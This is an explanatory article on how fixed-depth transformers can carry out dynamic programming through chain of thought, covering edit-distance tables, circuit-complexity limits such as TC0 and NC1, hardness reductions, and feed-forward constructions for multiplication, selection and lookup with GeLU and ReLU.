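# How fixed-depth networks can carry out dynamic programming through chain of thought

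## Dynamic programming, transformers and chain of thought

Dynamic programming (DP) solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it in order and storing each answer for later steps to reuse. Richard Bellman set out the theory in 1954, and textbooks apply it to tasks such as comparing two strings or testing whether a sentence fits a grammar. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step work before it emits a token (a word, part of a word or other symbol). Filling in a DP table of stored answers for a long input takes many more steps than those layers allow.

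A language model can, however, write down intermediate results and read them back, which is called chain of thought (CoT). In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer whose depth and width don't grow with input length can fill in a DP table this way, one cell at a time.

### Dynamic programming

A dynamic programming algorithm has four parts: a set of states, a transition function, an order in which to solve the states, and an aggregation step that produces the final answer. One example computes edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, an insertion or a deletion costs 2 and a replacement costs 3, so replacing a letter costs less than deleting it and inserting another.

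A state is the index of one subproblem. Here each state is a pair (j, k), and the answer to its subproblem, dp(j, k), is the cost of turning the first j letters of the first string into the first k letters of the second. Strings of lengths n₁ and n₂ give a table of (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) states.

The transition function computes the answer for one state from the input and the answers for earlier states. On the edges of the table one of the strings is empty, so dp(0, k) = 2k and dp(j, 0) = 2j. Everywhere else,

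dp(j, k) = min( dp(j, k−1) + 2, dp(j−1, k) + 2, dp(j−1, k−1) + r ),

where r is 0 if the j-th letter of the first string equals the k-th letter of the second, and 3 otherwise. The three options correspond to ending with an insertion, with a deletion, or with a replacement (free if the letters already match).

The states can be computed in any order that puts each state after the ones it depends on. For edit distance, the simplest order is row by row. Within a row, (j, k+1) comes after (j, k), and when row j ends, the next state is (j+1, 0). Aggregation is trivial here because the answer is the value in the last cell. Other problems need a maximum, minimum or sum over many cells.

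Turning "ab" into "b" takes six cells:

| Cell (j, k) | Subproblem | Calculation | dp(j, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | empty string to empty string | nothing to do | 0 |
| (0, 1) | empty string to "b" | one insertion | 2 |
| (1, 0) | "a" to empty string | one deletion | 2 |
| (1, 1) | "a" to "b" | min(2 + 2, 2 + 2, 0 + 3) | 3 |
| (2, 0) | "ab" to empty string | two deletions | 4 |
| (2, 1) | "ab" to "b" | min(4 + 2, 3 + 2, 2 + 0) | 2 |

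The edit distance is 2, which comes from deleting the "a" and keeping the "b". The last cell takes its value from (1, 0), three cells back in the order. A procedure that kept only its most recent result would have a 4 and get the wrong answer.

Feng and colleagues put a restriction on the transition function that matters for everything they prove. They write it as

dp(i) = f( n, i, input tokens at positions g(n, i), answers for states h(n, i) ),

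where i is the state, n lists the lengths of the input strings, g picks out the input tokens that state i needs, h picks out the earlier states, and f combines them. Both g and h must return a constant number of items, however long the input. Edit distance qualifies with two letters and three earlier cells.

The longest increasing subsequence is the longest run of rising numbers left after deleting some entries from a list. The usual method for finding it does not qualify, because its answer for each position depends on every earlier position. Adding a second index fixes this. Let dp(j, k) be the length of the longest such subsequence that ends at position j and whose second-last element is at position k or earlier. Each state then depends on only two earlier ones, but the table is larger, with 5,050 states instead of 100 for a list of 100 numbers.

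### The table as a chain of thought

To turn the table into a chain of thought, write the input, then each state with its answer in the chosen order, then the final answer:

`a b | b |  (0,0):0  (0,1):2  (1,0):2  (1,1):3  (2,0):4  (2,1):2  answer: 2`

The model receives everything up to the second vertical bar and has to generate the rest. The chain includes every cell of the table, so it grows as fast as the table does, and two strings of 20 letters need 441 cells.

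In the theorem, the network outputs each pair of state and answer as a single list of numbers, whereas a language model picks each token from a finite vocabulary. A rounding step moves the list to the nearest valid value, which then goes directly back into the network as input. Feng and colleagues use this set-up because it makes numerical values easy to handle, but their experiments use ordinary tokens.

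### Inside a decoder transformer

The proofs concern decoders, the transformers that generate text from left to right. A decoder first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors, one per position, then pass through L layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each position computes three vectors from its current contents: a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. A weighting function converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. If the query at one position encodes "cell (1, 0)" and the keys encode which cell each position holds, the position that holds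 (1, 0) can get the highest score. A causal mask excludes later positions, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these lookups in parallel, each called an attention head.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple non-linear function (the activation function) to each number, then another linear map. Feng and colleagues use GeLU, a smooth activation function. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

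Residual connections join a layer's two parts, attention and the MLP. If x is a position's vector on entering a layer, the layer computes y = x + attention(x) and outputs y + MLP(y). Each part adds to the vector without overwriting it, so a fact computed in an early layer can survive to a late one. Both definitions omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical models include. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how one models it.

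After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. The model appends that token to the sequence and runs again, and repeats this until it emits an end token.

This loop supplies serial steps that the layers lack. In the table for two 20-letter strings, a chain of 39 cells runs from (1, 1) to (20, 20), each depending on the one before. A three-layer network has three rounds of attention per pass, and each layer can read only what the layer below it produced at the same position or earlier ones. Later positions can therefore use the top layer's result only if the model emits it as a token, which re-enters at the bottom and is available to all the layers. Writing 441 cells gives the network 441 successive passes. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in "effective depth", which becomes proportional to the length of the chain of thought.

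This explains how the loop can help, but it does not prove that a single pass must fail, because a problem that looks serial may have a shortcut. Parity, for example, is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method reads the bits in turn and flips its answer at each 1, but a circuit that counts all the 1s at once can solve the problem in a constant number of steps. Showing that a problem has no such shortcut requires a theory of what shallow computations can do.

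### Attention, precision and circuits

That theory depends on two modelling choices. The first is how attention turns scores into weights. Softmax attention, which practical models use, gives position j a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so every visible position gets some weight. Theorists also study hard attention, which ignores all but the top-scoring positions and is easier to analyse. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, distinguish two versions. Unique hard attention picks a single position even when several tie. Averaging hard attention averages equally over all the tied positions, which lets a network count.

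The other choice is how many bits each number inside the network may have. With unlimited precision, one number could encode the entire input, which no real machine allows. A constant number of bits is too few, because averaging evenly over an input of length n gives each position a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. Most of the proofs assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of n. A number can then hold a position or a table entry but not the whole input. Feng and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic because machines use 16 or 32 bits per number while inputs run to thousands of tokens.

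Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures the number of serial steps. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. In all the classes below, circuit size grows at most polynomially in n.

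| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to a gate | Does a string of bits contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half the bits 1? |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs | What is the value of a formula such as (1 AND 0) OR 1? |
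| P | anything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, with no limit on depth | Given a context-free grammar and a string, can the grammar generate the string? |

Each class contains the one above it. TC0 is known to be strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but no one has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P remains open. The November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, has not changed this. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *VP ≠ VNP* that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

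Without a chain of thought, transformers are limited to the lower classes in this table. Hao and colleagues proved that a transformer with unique hard attention stays within AC0, so it can compute neither majority nor parity. Transformers with softmax attention and log precision can compute more but stay within TC0. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude that these transformers probably cannot evaluate Boolean formulas. This conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

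### What "can" means

Feng and colleagues say their main theorem shows that "LLMs with CoT can solve all DP problems satisfying the above assumptions". Such sentences are common in the literature, and "can" may have any of three meanings in them.

The weakest claim is about expressivity: some setting of the network's weights computes the function. One proves it by constructing such weights. A separate claim, about learnability, is that a training procedure finds suitable weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. A third claim is that a deployed model's actual weights carry out this computation when someone gives it a problem. A correct answer is weak evidence for the third claim, since the model might reach it through a different computation.

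A transformer may fail to learn a function that its architecture can express, and parity is an example. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports that Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a fixed-depth softmax transformer that computes parity. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained small transformers on parity in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the networks failed to fit even their training data. The same study compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments on transformers that answer in a single pass. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The researchers attribute this to the fact that many predictions of easiness rely on handcrafted constructions, which training may not find. They also found that large pretrained models behave differently from small ones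 trained from scratch, so learnability results from small networks may not carry over to deployed models.

The DP theorem is about expressivity, and it is narrower than the quoted sentence suggests. It applies to DP problems whose table has polynomial size and whose component functions can be approximated efficiently by a small feed-forward network. For any such problem and any maximum length n, there exists a transformer that generates the correct answer for all inputs of length up to n. Its depth, width and number of heads do not depend on n, and its weights are at most polynomially large in n.

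The theorem is stated in the order "for every n there exists", so the weights may differ for each n as long as the architecture stays the same size. It does not guarantee one transformer that works at all lengths, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey defines a transformer as handling inputs of any length, just as a finite automaton does. The theorem therefore leaves open length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Later work has moved towards the stronger guarantee. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers with chain of thought can simulate any computer program in a way that generalises across lengths.

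## Proofs that a direct answer is not enough

The usual proof that a transformer cannot answer a problem directly first shows that whatever a fixed-depth transformer computes in a single pass lies in TC0. It then shows that the problem is NC1-hard, meaning that a TC0 method for solving it would give a TC0 method for every problem in NC1. Finally, it assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they do, no fixed-depth transformer of polynomial size can solve the problem in one pass at every input length.

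### A single pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the first step for transformers with log precision. They replaced each operation in the network with a small circuit. A number with about log n bits can take only polynomially many values, so a circuit can multiply two such numbers, or apply an exponential or an activation function, by looking up the result in a table of polynomial size. Attention is harder because its weighted average sums over as many as n positions, but threshold circuits, which are built from majority gates, can add n numbers in constant depth. Each layer, and therefore any fixed stack of layers, becomes a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input grows, although its width increases.

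Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the design of transformers, which lets hardware process all positions in parallel. They expect any equally parallel architecture to face similar restrictions. Their proof covers a transformer that outputs a yes-or-no label, and Feng and colleagues note that the proof extends easily to one that picks a token from a finite vocabulary.

The limit applies to networks whose size is polynomial in n. A constant-depth transformer with n attention heads and width proportional to n can gather the whole input at its last position, where a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function of it. The impossibility theorems show that for some problems this MLP must be larger than any polynomial in n.

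### From automata to linear equations

Feng and colleagues prove hardness for two mathematical tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both use arithmetic modulo a prime p, so that every number fits in a finite vocabulary. Each proof is a reduction, which translates a problem already proved to be among the hardest in NC1 into one of these tasks. The translation must require little computation, because otherwise it might solve the hard problem itself.

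The proof for arithmetic starts with the problem of evaluating a Boolean formula. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes a × b, and a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b). The formula (1 AND 0) OR 1 becomes 1 − (1 − 1 × 0) × (1 − 1), which equals 1, the formula's truth value. Translating a formula only requires matching brackets and inserting symbols, which TC0 circuits can do by counting.

The reduction to linear equations starts from a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of internal states (unrelated to the states of a DP table) that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the new state, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. For a string of n symbols, Feng and colleagues introduce a variable x(i, q) for every position i from 0 to n and every automaton state q, plus one more variable, x*.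 With q₀ as the starting state, the equations are:

- x(0, q₀) = 1, and x(0, q) = 0 for every other q;
- x(i, q) = the sum of x(i−1, r) over all states r from which the i-th symbol leads to q;
- x* = the sum of x(n, q) over all accepting states q.

These equations force x(i, q) to equal 1 exactly when the automaton is in state q after i symbols. This holds at i = 0 by the first line. If it holds at i − 1, exactly one variable x(i−1, r) equals 1, and the i-th symbol leads from r to exactly one new state. The variable for that state then equals 1, and the other variables for step i equal 0. So x* is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it does not, for every prime p.

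Take an automaton that tracks parity, with states E (an even number of 1s so far) and O (odd), starting in E and accepting in O. On the string "10" the system has seven variables:

| After | Equations | Values |
|---|---|---|
| no symbols | x(0, E) = 1; x(0, O) = 0 | 1; 0 |
| "1" | x(1, E) = x(0, O); x(1, O) = x(0, E) | 0; 1 |
| "10" | x(2, E) = x(1, E); x(2, O) = x(1, O) | 0; 1 |
| the end | x* = x(2, O) | 1 |

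Each coefficient depends on at most one symbol of the string, so an extremely shallow circuit can write out the whole system. Any TC0 method for solving linear equations could therefore also run the automaton in TC0. However, a "direct" answer to a system of equations is several tokens long, so later tokens could use earlier ones. Feng and colleagues prevent this from helping the model find x* by ordering the variables so that it must output x* first, after a single pass.

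The parity automaton is easy to run, so it can't be used to prove hardness. Barrington's theorem shows that running certain other automata, called unsolvable, is as hard as any problem in NC1. A standard example tracks the arrangement of five objects while each symbol shuffles them. The proof represents "true" by a particular shuffle and "false" by leaving the objects alone. The sequence for a AND b applies a's shuffle, then b's, then undoes a's, then undoes b's. Everything cancels if either input is false, but if both are true, some shuffle is left over because the order of shuffles matters. With five objects, the shuffles can be chosen so that the leftover one serves as "true" in the next AND. Each level of a formula makes the sequence about four times longer, so a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. In solvable automata, such as the parity one, repeating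 this construction eventually cancels everything.

### The assumption behind the theorems

These reductions would rule nothing out if TC0 and NC1 were equal. The separation still appears to be unproved as of early December 2026, although AI systems have recently settled several related questions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website of manuscripts from an internal OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7. None of their titles indicates a separation of TC0 from NC1. A late November blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes newer lower bounds, including one for matrix multiplication, but not this separation. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that alone would not separate TC0 from NC1, since both lie inside P.

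Existing lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are weak. A circuit of depth d for parity needs at least about n^(1 + c^−d) wires, where c is roughly 2.4, which is barely more than n for large d. Yet a bound that looks only slightly stronger would show that TC0 and NC1 are different. It would be enough to prove a bound of the same form for a suitable NC1-complete problem and for every c above 1.

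### Grammar membership

Arithmetic and linear equations are not usually treated as DP problems, so Feng and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for one that is, membership testing for context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". Membership testing means deciding whether the rules can generate a given string. The textbook method fills in a table showing which grammar symbols can generate each stretch of the string.

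The theorem assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Under this assumption, at least one context-free language is too hard for a direct answer. Whatever depth L and polynomial width limit Q one chooses, at some input length n every log-precision transformer with L layers and a width of up to Q(n) gets at least one string wrong.

The proof is short. Every language that a finite automaton can recognise is also context-free, so Barrington's automata supply the hard example, and the hard language needs no nested grammatical structure. An automaton uses only a constant amount of memory, and its DP table is a single row in which dp(i) is the automaton's state after i symbols, computed from dp(i−1) and the i-th symbol. The total work is small enough for a chain of thought to write out in n steps. Under the assumption, a direct answer fails because no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute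 the result of those n steps.

In the theorem, the grammar is fixed and the input is only the string. In the universal version, the grammar is also part of the input. Jones and Laaser proved that this version is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P reduces to it. Fixed-grammar membership is very unlikely to be that hard, because parallel algorithms can solve it in a number of steps that grows only with the square of log n. A fixed-depth transformer that answered the universal version directly would put all of P inside TC0, so ruling it out requires only that TC0 and P differ, which is a weaker assumption than the theorem's. Feng and colleagues use the universal version to support their claim that transformers with enough chain-of-thought steps can solve P-complete problems. An early version of their paper contained a mistake about the P-completeness of membership testing, which they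 thank David Chiang for pointing out.

Feng and colleagues do not prove such a theorem for edit distance or the longest increasing subsequence, the two DP problems in their experiments. Their evidence for these problems is that the models they trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60% accuracy, but a training failure could produce the same result. The long chain of dependent cells in an edit-distance table also doesn't prove that the problem is serial. The edit distance is the smallest total weight of any path across the table, and a parallel algorithm can find it by repeatedly joining short paths into paths twice as long. For two 20-letter strings, this takes six rounds, while following the chain of cells takes 39 steps. The number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the length, so this algorithm doesn't show that a fixed-depth network can compute edit distance.

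### A lower bound without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that does not depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. Their task is sequential function composition: the input specifies a series of functions, and the model has to apply them in turn, feeding each result into the next function. They show that a decoder with L layers cannot compose L functions in this way whenever

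H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d is their dimension, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the prompt. The product on the left is the amount of information that one layer of attention can deliver to one position.

Proving a result this general for encoders, in which every position receives information from the whole input, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that it would give lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit on which the standard techniques fail. Chen, Peng and Wu avoid this obstacle by using the causal mask of decoders. In a decoder, the information a position passes on cannot depend on later text, and the amount it can pass on is limited.

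This unconditional bound is much weaker than the conditional theorems, which rule out every polynomial width. For a two-layer decoder, it rules out only products H × d × p up to n^(1/256). With L layers, the bound begins to apply at a prompt length of (H × d × p)^(2^(4L)), so a single layer with a product of 1,000 would need a prompt of 10^48 tokens. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the required length is about 10^(10^34.4) tokens for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B and about 10^(10^77.8) for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B. The prompts in that study were between a hundred and a few thousand tokens long. The bound therefore never applies in practice, and Kurtulush uses it only to motivate studying how many serial steps a question requires.

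The conditional theorems give no usable lengths either, because they show only that a network of a given size fails at some length n, not how large n is.

### Which tasks need no chain of thought

The theorems on arithmetic, equations and grammars are also worst-case statements, so a model that got one string in a billion wrong would be consistent with them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CEILING OF A TASK*, instead study how accurate a direct answer can be on average. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a TC0 circuit of given depth and size can reach on inputs from a given distribution. Running a transformer once, or any constant number of times, is equivalent to running such a circuit, so no training method can raise its accuracy above the ceiling. A task with a ceiling of 1 needs no chain of thought in principle.

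Their test cases are products in finite groups. The input is a sequence of n random group elements, and the answer is their product, which a chain of thought can build up one element at a time. Three of the groups have 60 elements each, so a random guess is right one time in 60:

| Group | What its elements are | Ceiling | Accuracy without a chain, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | numbers added modulo 60 | 1 | 1 |
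| A4 × Z5 | even shuffles of four objects, paired with numbers modulo 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A5 | even shuffles of five objects | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

A5 is the group of even shuffles of five objects, meaning those that an even number of swaps can produce. Barrington's theorem relies on groups of this kind. He and colleagues call A5's word problem, the task of computing the product, maximally serial because a shallow circuit can do no better than guess on long inputs. This again assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise a TC0 circuit could compute the product exactly. S5, the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects, is slightly easier. A circuit can determine whether the combined shuffle is even or odd, which halves the number of candidates, but it cannot get close to full accuracy.

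The last column of the table shows results for four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained from scratch. Without a chain of thought, these models learned only as much of the answer as counting can determine. In Z60, counting gives the whole answer. In A4 × Z5, it only narrows the 60 elements down to four. A shallow circuit can find the exact answer in A4 × Z5, but the models did not learn it in training. A model can therefore need a chain of thought in practice even when the task does not require one in theory.

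On A5, models trained to write out the running product were right every time on inputs of up to 128 elements, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, against 0.0167 for guessing. Theory predicts this, because a replacement that ignores the chain's content leaves the model with only a constant number of useful passes. The same reasoning implies that filler tokens can help only on tasks that benefit from more parallel computation, since they give the network more positions to compute with but no more serial steps.

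These experiments also show the input lengths at which models fail, which the theorems do not give. On A5, models without a chain of thought failed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 elements with four. With eight layers they still scored 0.886 at 64 elements, so depth can substitute for a chain of thought on short inputs.

Models that wrote down only every k-th running product stayed at chance, and only a chain with one step per element worked. No theorem rules out a chain that records every second product, because a single pass can easily multiply two group elements at once and a chain half as long as the input still grows with the input. More likely, training did not find a way to do it.

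He and colleagues also gave the A5 task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right on products of four elements and 29% on products of eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model scored above 3%. The paper presents this as agreeing with the theory, but the models did equally badly without a chain on Z60 and A4 × Z5, whose ceilings are 1, so the seriality of A5 can't explain their failure.

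## What one feed-forward layer can compute, and why the activation function matters

With a chain of thought, each pass has to compute only one cell of the table. Attention retrieves the letters and earlier answers that the cell depends on, and the feed-forward layers do the arithmetic. Feng and colleagues prove in five lemmas that one feed-forward layer with GeLU activation can multiply two numbers, simulate a ReLU layer, apply a linear map, select one of two values, and look up an entry in a table. The size of such a layer is its hidden width, the number of values to which it applies the activation function.

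Each lemma allows a small error ε, which larger weights can reduce without extra units. But the weights must not grow too fast. With log precision, numbers can be as large as a polynomial in n, with a rounding error of one over a polynomial. Each layer can magnify rounding errors by a factor that depends on its weights. If the weights are polynomial and the number of layers is fixed, the final error stays small. Errors don't build up along the chain, because the theorem's set-up rounds each answer before the network reads it back. When the answers are whole numbers, this rounding removes any error below 1/2.

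### Multiplication

GeLU(x) equals xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x),

GeLU(x) + GeLU(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1).

Near zero, Φ(x) is approximately 1/2 + x/√(2π), so the right-hand side is approximately √(2/π)·x². Two hidden units can therefore square a number, up to a constant factor, and four can multiply two numbers, because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab.

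The approximation holds only for small inputs, so the layer first divides them by a large number λ and scales the result back up at the end:

f(a, b) = (√(2π)·λ²/8) · [ GeLU((a+b)/λ) + GeLU(−(a+b)/λ) − GeLU((a−b)/λ) − GeLU(−(a−b)/λ) ].

The bracket is close to √(2/π)·4ab/λ², and the factor in front turns this into ab.

To multiply 3 by 2 with λ = 50, the four units receive 0.1, −0.1, 0.02 and −0.02. The first two outputs add up to 0.0079656 and the last two to 0.0003191. Multiplying the difference, 0.0076465, by the factor of about 783.3 gives 5.99.

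For inputs between −M and M, Feng and colleagues prove that the error is below 10M³/(3λ), so any λ ≥ 10M³/(3ε) keeps it below ε. With M = 3 and ε = 0.01, λ = 9,000 is enough. With M = 3 and λ = 50, the bound is 1.8, but the actual error for 3 × 2 is about 0.01.

The gap arises because the proof allows for a cubic error term, but GeLU's expansion at zero has no cubic term: x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + …. The main error in the product is therefore ab(a² + b²)/(3λ²). This error shrinks as 1/λ², and a λ of about 74 is enough to keep it below 0.01 for all inputs up to 3.

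The loose condition doesn't harm the theorem, which needs only a polynomial bound, but it would amplify rounding errors on real hardware. The factor in front of the bracket, which multiplies any rounding error in the hidden units, is about 783 for λ = 50 and about 25 million for λ = 9,000. A rounding error of 0.0001 in the bracket would change the result by 0.08 for λ = 50 and by about 2,500 for λ = 9,000.

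Three hidden units are enough for a slightly different recipe. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of weight settings for common operations, give the formula

xy ≈ √(π/2) · ( GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y) ).

The linear terms of the expansion cancel, and the squares leave (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. The error is at most (|x| + |y|)³/4. This bound is tiny for small inputs but about 31 for x = 3 and y = 2. Without scaling, the formula gives 0.06 for 3 × 2 instead of 6.

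The recipe comes from *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to construct transformers that carry out steps of linear regression. The paper mentions that the inputs must be scaled down and the output scaled back up. One intermediate line of its derivation has twice the correct coefficient for x², but the final formula is right. With λ = 50, the three-unit version gives 5.98 for 3 × 2, which is slightly less accurate than the four-unit version.

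### Imitating ReLU

GeLU is curved near zero, but at large scales it looks like ReLU. Feng and colleagues use this to approximate ReLU with GeLU(λy)/λ. The error is |y| times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds λ|y|, which is never more than 1/(√(2π)·λ), or about 0.4/λ. With λ = 100, the approximation is within 0.004 of ReLU at every y.

Any two-layer ReLU network can therefore be converted to a GeLU network of the same width by multiplying the first set of weights by λ and dividing the second by λ. If the original weights are at most M and the hidden width is d, then λ = Md/(√(2π)·ε) keeps the total error below ε, however large the inputs are. A layer can thus scale its inputs down to use GeLU's curvature, or scale them up to approximate ReLU.

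The proofs of the other three lemmas give exact ReLU constructions and then convert them to GeLU in this way.

**Linear maps.** A ReLU layer can apply any matrix W to its input x, because

Wx = ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(−Wx).

Feng and colleagues' proof has a misprinted plus sign between the two terms, which would make the formula compute absolute values and turn −2 into 2. The lemma itself is correct. GeLU does not need to imitate ReLU here, since GeLU(z) − GeLU(−z) = z(Φ(z) + Φ(−z)) = z exactly. Yang and colleagues show that a layer can also use linear maps to overwrite a number, by subtracting the old value to cancel the residual connection.

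**Selection.** The output should be x if a control number t is positive and y if t is negative. For single numbers between −M and M, and with |t| at least α, the formula is

ReLU(x + Mt/α) − ReLU(Mt/α) + ReLU(y − Mt/α) − ReLU(−Mt/α).

Suppose x = 7, y = 4, M = 10 and α = 1. If t = 1, the terms sum to 17 − 10 + 0 − 0 = 7, and if t = −1, they sum to 0 − 0 + 14 − 10 = 4. The control number t has to stay away from zero because the layer's output changes continuously with t, while a selection jumps from y to x. This is easy to arrange with whole numbers. For example, to test whether a whole number j is at least 1, one can set t = j − 1/2, which is always at least 1/2 away from zero.

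**Lookup tables.** Suppose a table has k indices, each with d possible values. The input gives each index as a vector with a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere. The layer has one hidden unit for each of the dᵏ combinations of index values. Each unit adds up the k input entries for its combination, doubles the sum and subtracts 2k − 1. The result is 1 if all k indices match and −1 or less otherwise, so only the matching unit is active after ReLU. The second linear map then outputs the table entry for that unit. Errors of up to 1/(2k) in each input entry cannot activate a wrong unit.

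Feng and colleagues use lookup tables for arithmetic modulo a prime. In their experiments the prime is 11, so a table with two indices needs 121 units. Lookup tables are not suitable for edit-distance costs, which grow with the length of the strings. A lookup table for two costs between 0 and 40 would need 1,681 units, and longer strings would need more, so the network's size would no longer be fixed.

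The lemmas state the following bounds:

| Lemma | Operation | Hidden width | Weights at most polynomial in | Error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.1 | multiply a and b | 4 | M, 1/ε | ε | a and b between −M and M |
| C.2 | imitate a ReLU layer | same as that layer | M, 1/ε | ε | that layer's weights at most M |
| C.3 | linear map with d outputs | 2d | M, 1/ε | ε | matrix entries at most M |
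| C.4 | select one of two vectors of d numbers | 2d + 2 | M, 1/α, 1/ε | ε | entries between −M and M; control number at least α from zero |
| C.5 | table with k indices of d values each | dᵏ | k, 1/ε | ε + 2kδ | input errors of at most δ, where δ ≤ 1/(2k) |

### Computing an edit-distance cell with ReLU

Edit distance needs no multiplication of two varying numbers. Its transition function takes minimums, adds constants and checks whether two letters are equal. A ReLU network can do all of this exactly, using three formulas:

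- min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).
- For whole numbers, ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a > b and 0 otherwise.
- If t is 0 or 1 and a lies between −M and M, then a × t = ReLU(a − M(1 − t)) − ReLU(−a − M(1 − t)).

Yang and colleagues list comparisons as inexact because a true comparison jumps from 0 to 1, while a ReLU layer's output has to slope between them. If the inputs are whole numbers, the slope can fit between two neighbouring values, so the layer computes the comparison exactly for every input.

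In the earlier example, which turned "ab" into "b", the last cell is (2, 1). Attention has fetched the two letters, both "b", and the three earlier answers: 4 from the cell to the left, 3 from the cell above and 2 from the diagonal. If each letter is coded as a whole number, two comparisons check whether either code is larger than the other. Neither is, so the replacement cost r is 0. At the same time, the first layer computes the smaller of 4 and 3 as 4 − ReLU(4 − 3) = 3. Adding the cost of 2 for an insertion or deletion gives 5. The second layer compares this with the diagonal option, 2 + 0, and computes 5 − ReLU(5 − 2) = 2, the correct answer.

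This takes two consecutive feed-forward layers. Feng and colleagues spread longer calculations over several transformer layers and set the attention weights in the extra layers to zero, while the residual connections carry the data through. Handling the edges of the table requires a selection, and so does finding the next cell, because the next cell depends on whether the row has ended.

The longest increasing subsequence needs a maximum, a comparison, and the product of a number and a bit. The transition function for grammar membership consists of yes-or-no logic. Feng and colleagues first check that ReLU networks can compute the transition functions of all three problems, then use the imitation lemma to extend the result to GeLU networks, so the calculations don't rely on the curve in GeLU.

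### Why ReLU struggles with products

The output of a ReLU layer is piecewise linear. With one input and w hidden units, its graph has at most w kinks, and so at most w + 1 straight segments, whatever its weights. On an interval of length h, any straight line differs from x² by at least h²/8 somewhere. To square every number from 0 to n with an error below 1/2, each segment must therefore be shorter than 2, so the layer needs more than n/2 segments and its width has to grow with n. Multiplying two varying numbers is at least as hard, because a layer that can multiply a by b can also square a by setting b = a.

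Scaling the inputs doesn't help either, since ReLU(x/λ) = ReLU(x)/λ. If ReLU replaces GeLU in the four-unit multiplication formula, the bracket becomes (|a + b| − |a − b|)/λ. For positive a and b, this is 2/λ times the smaller number, so the layer computes a minimum instead of a product.

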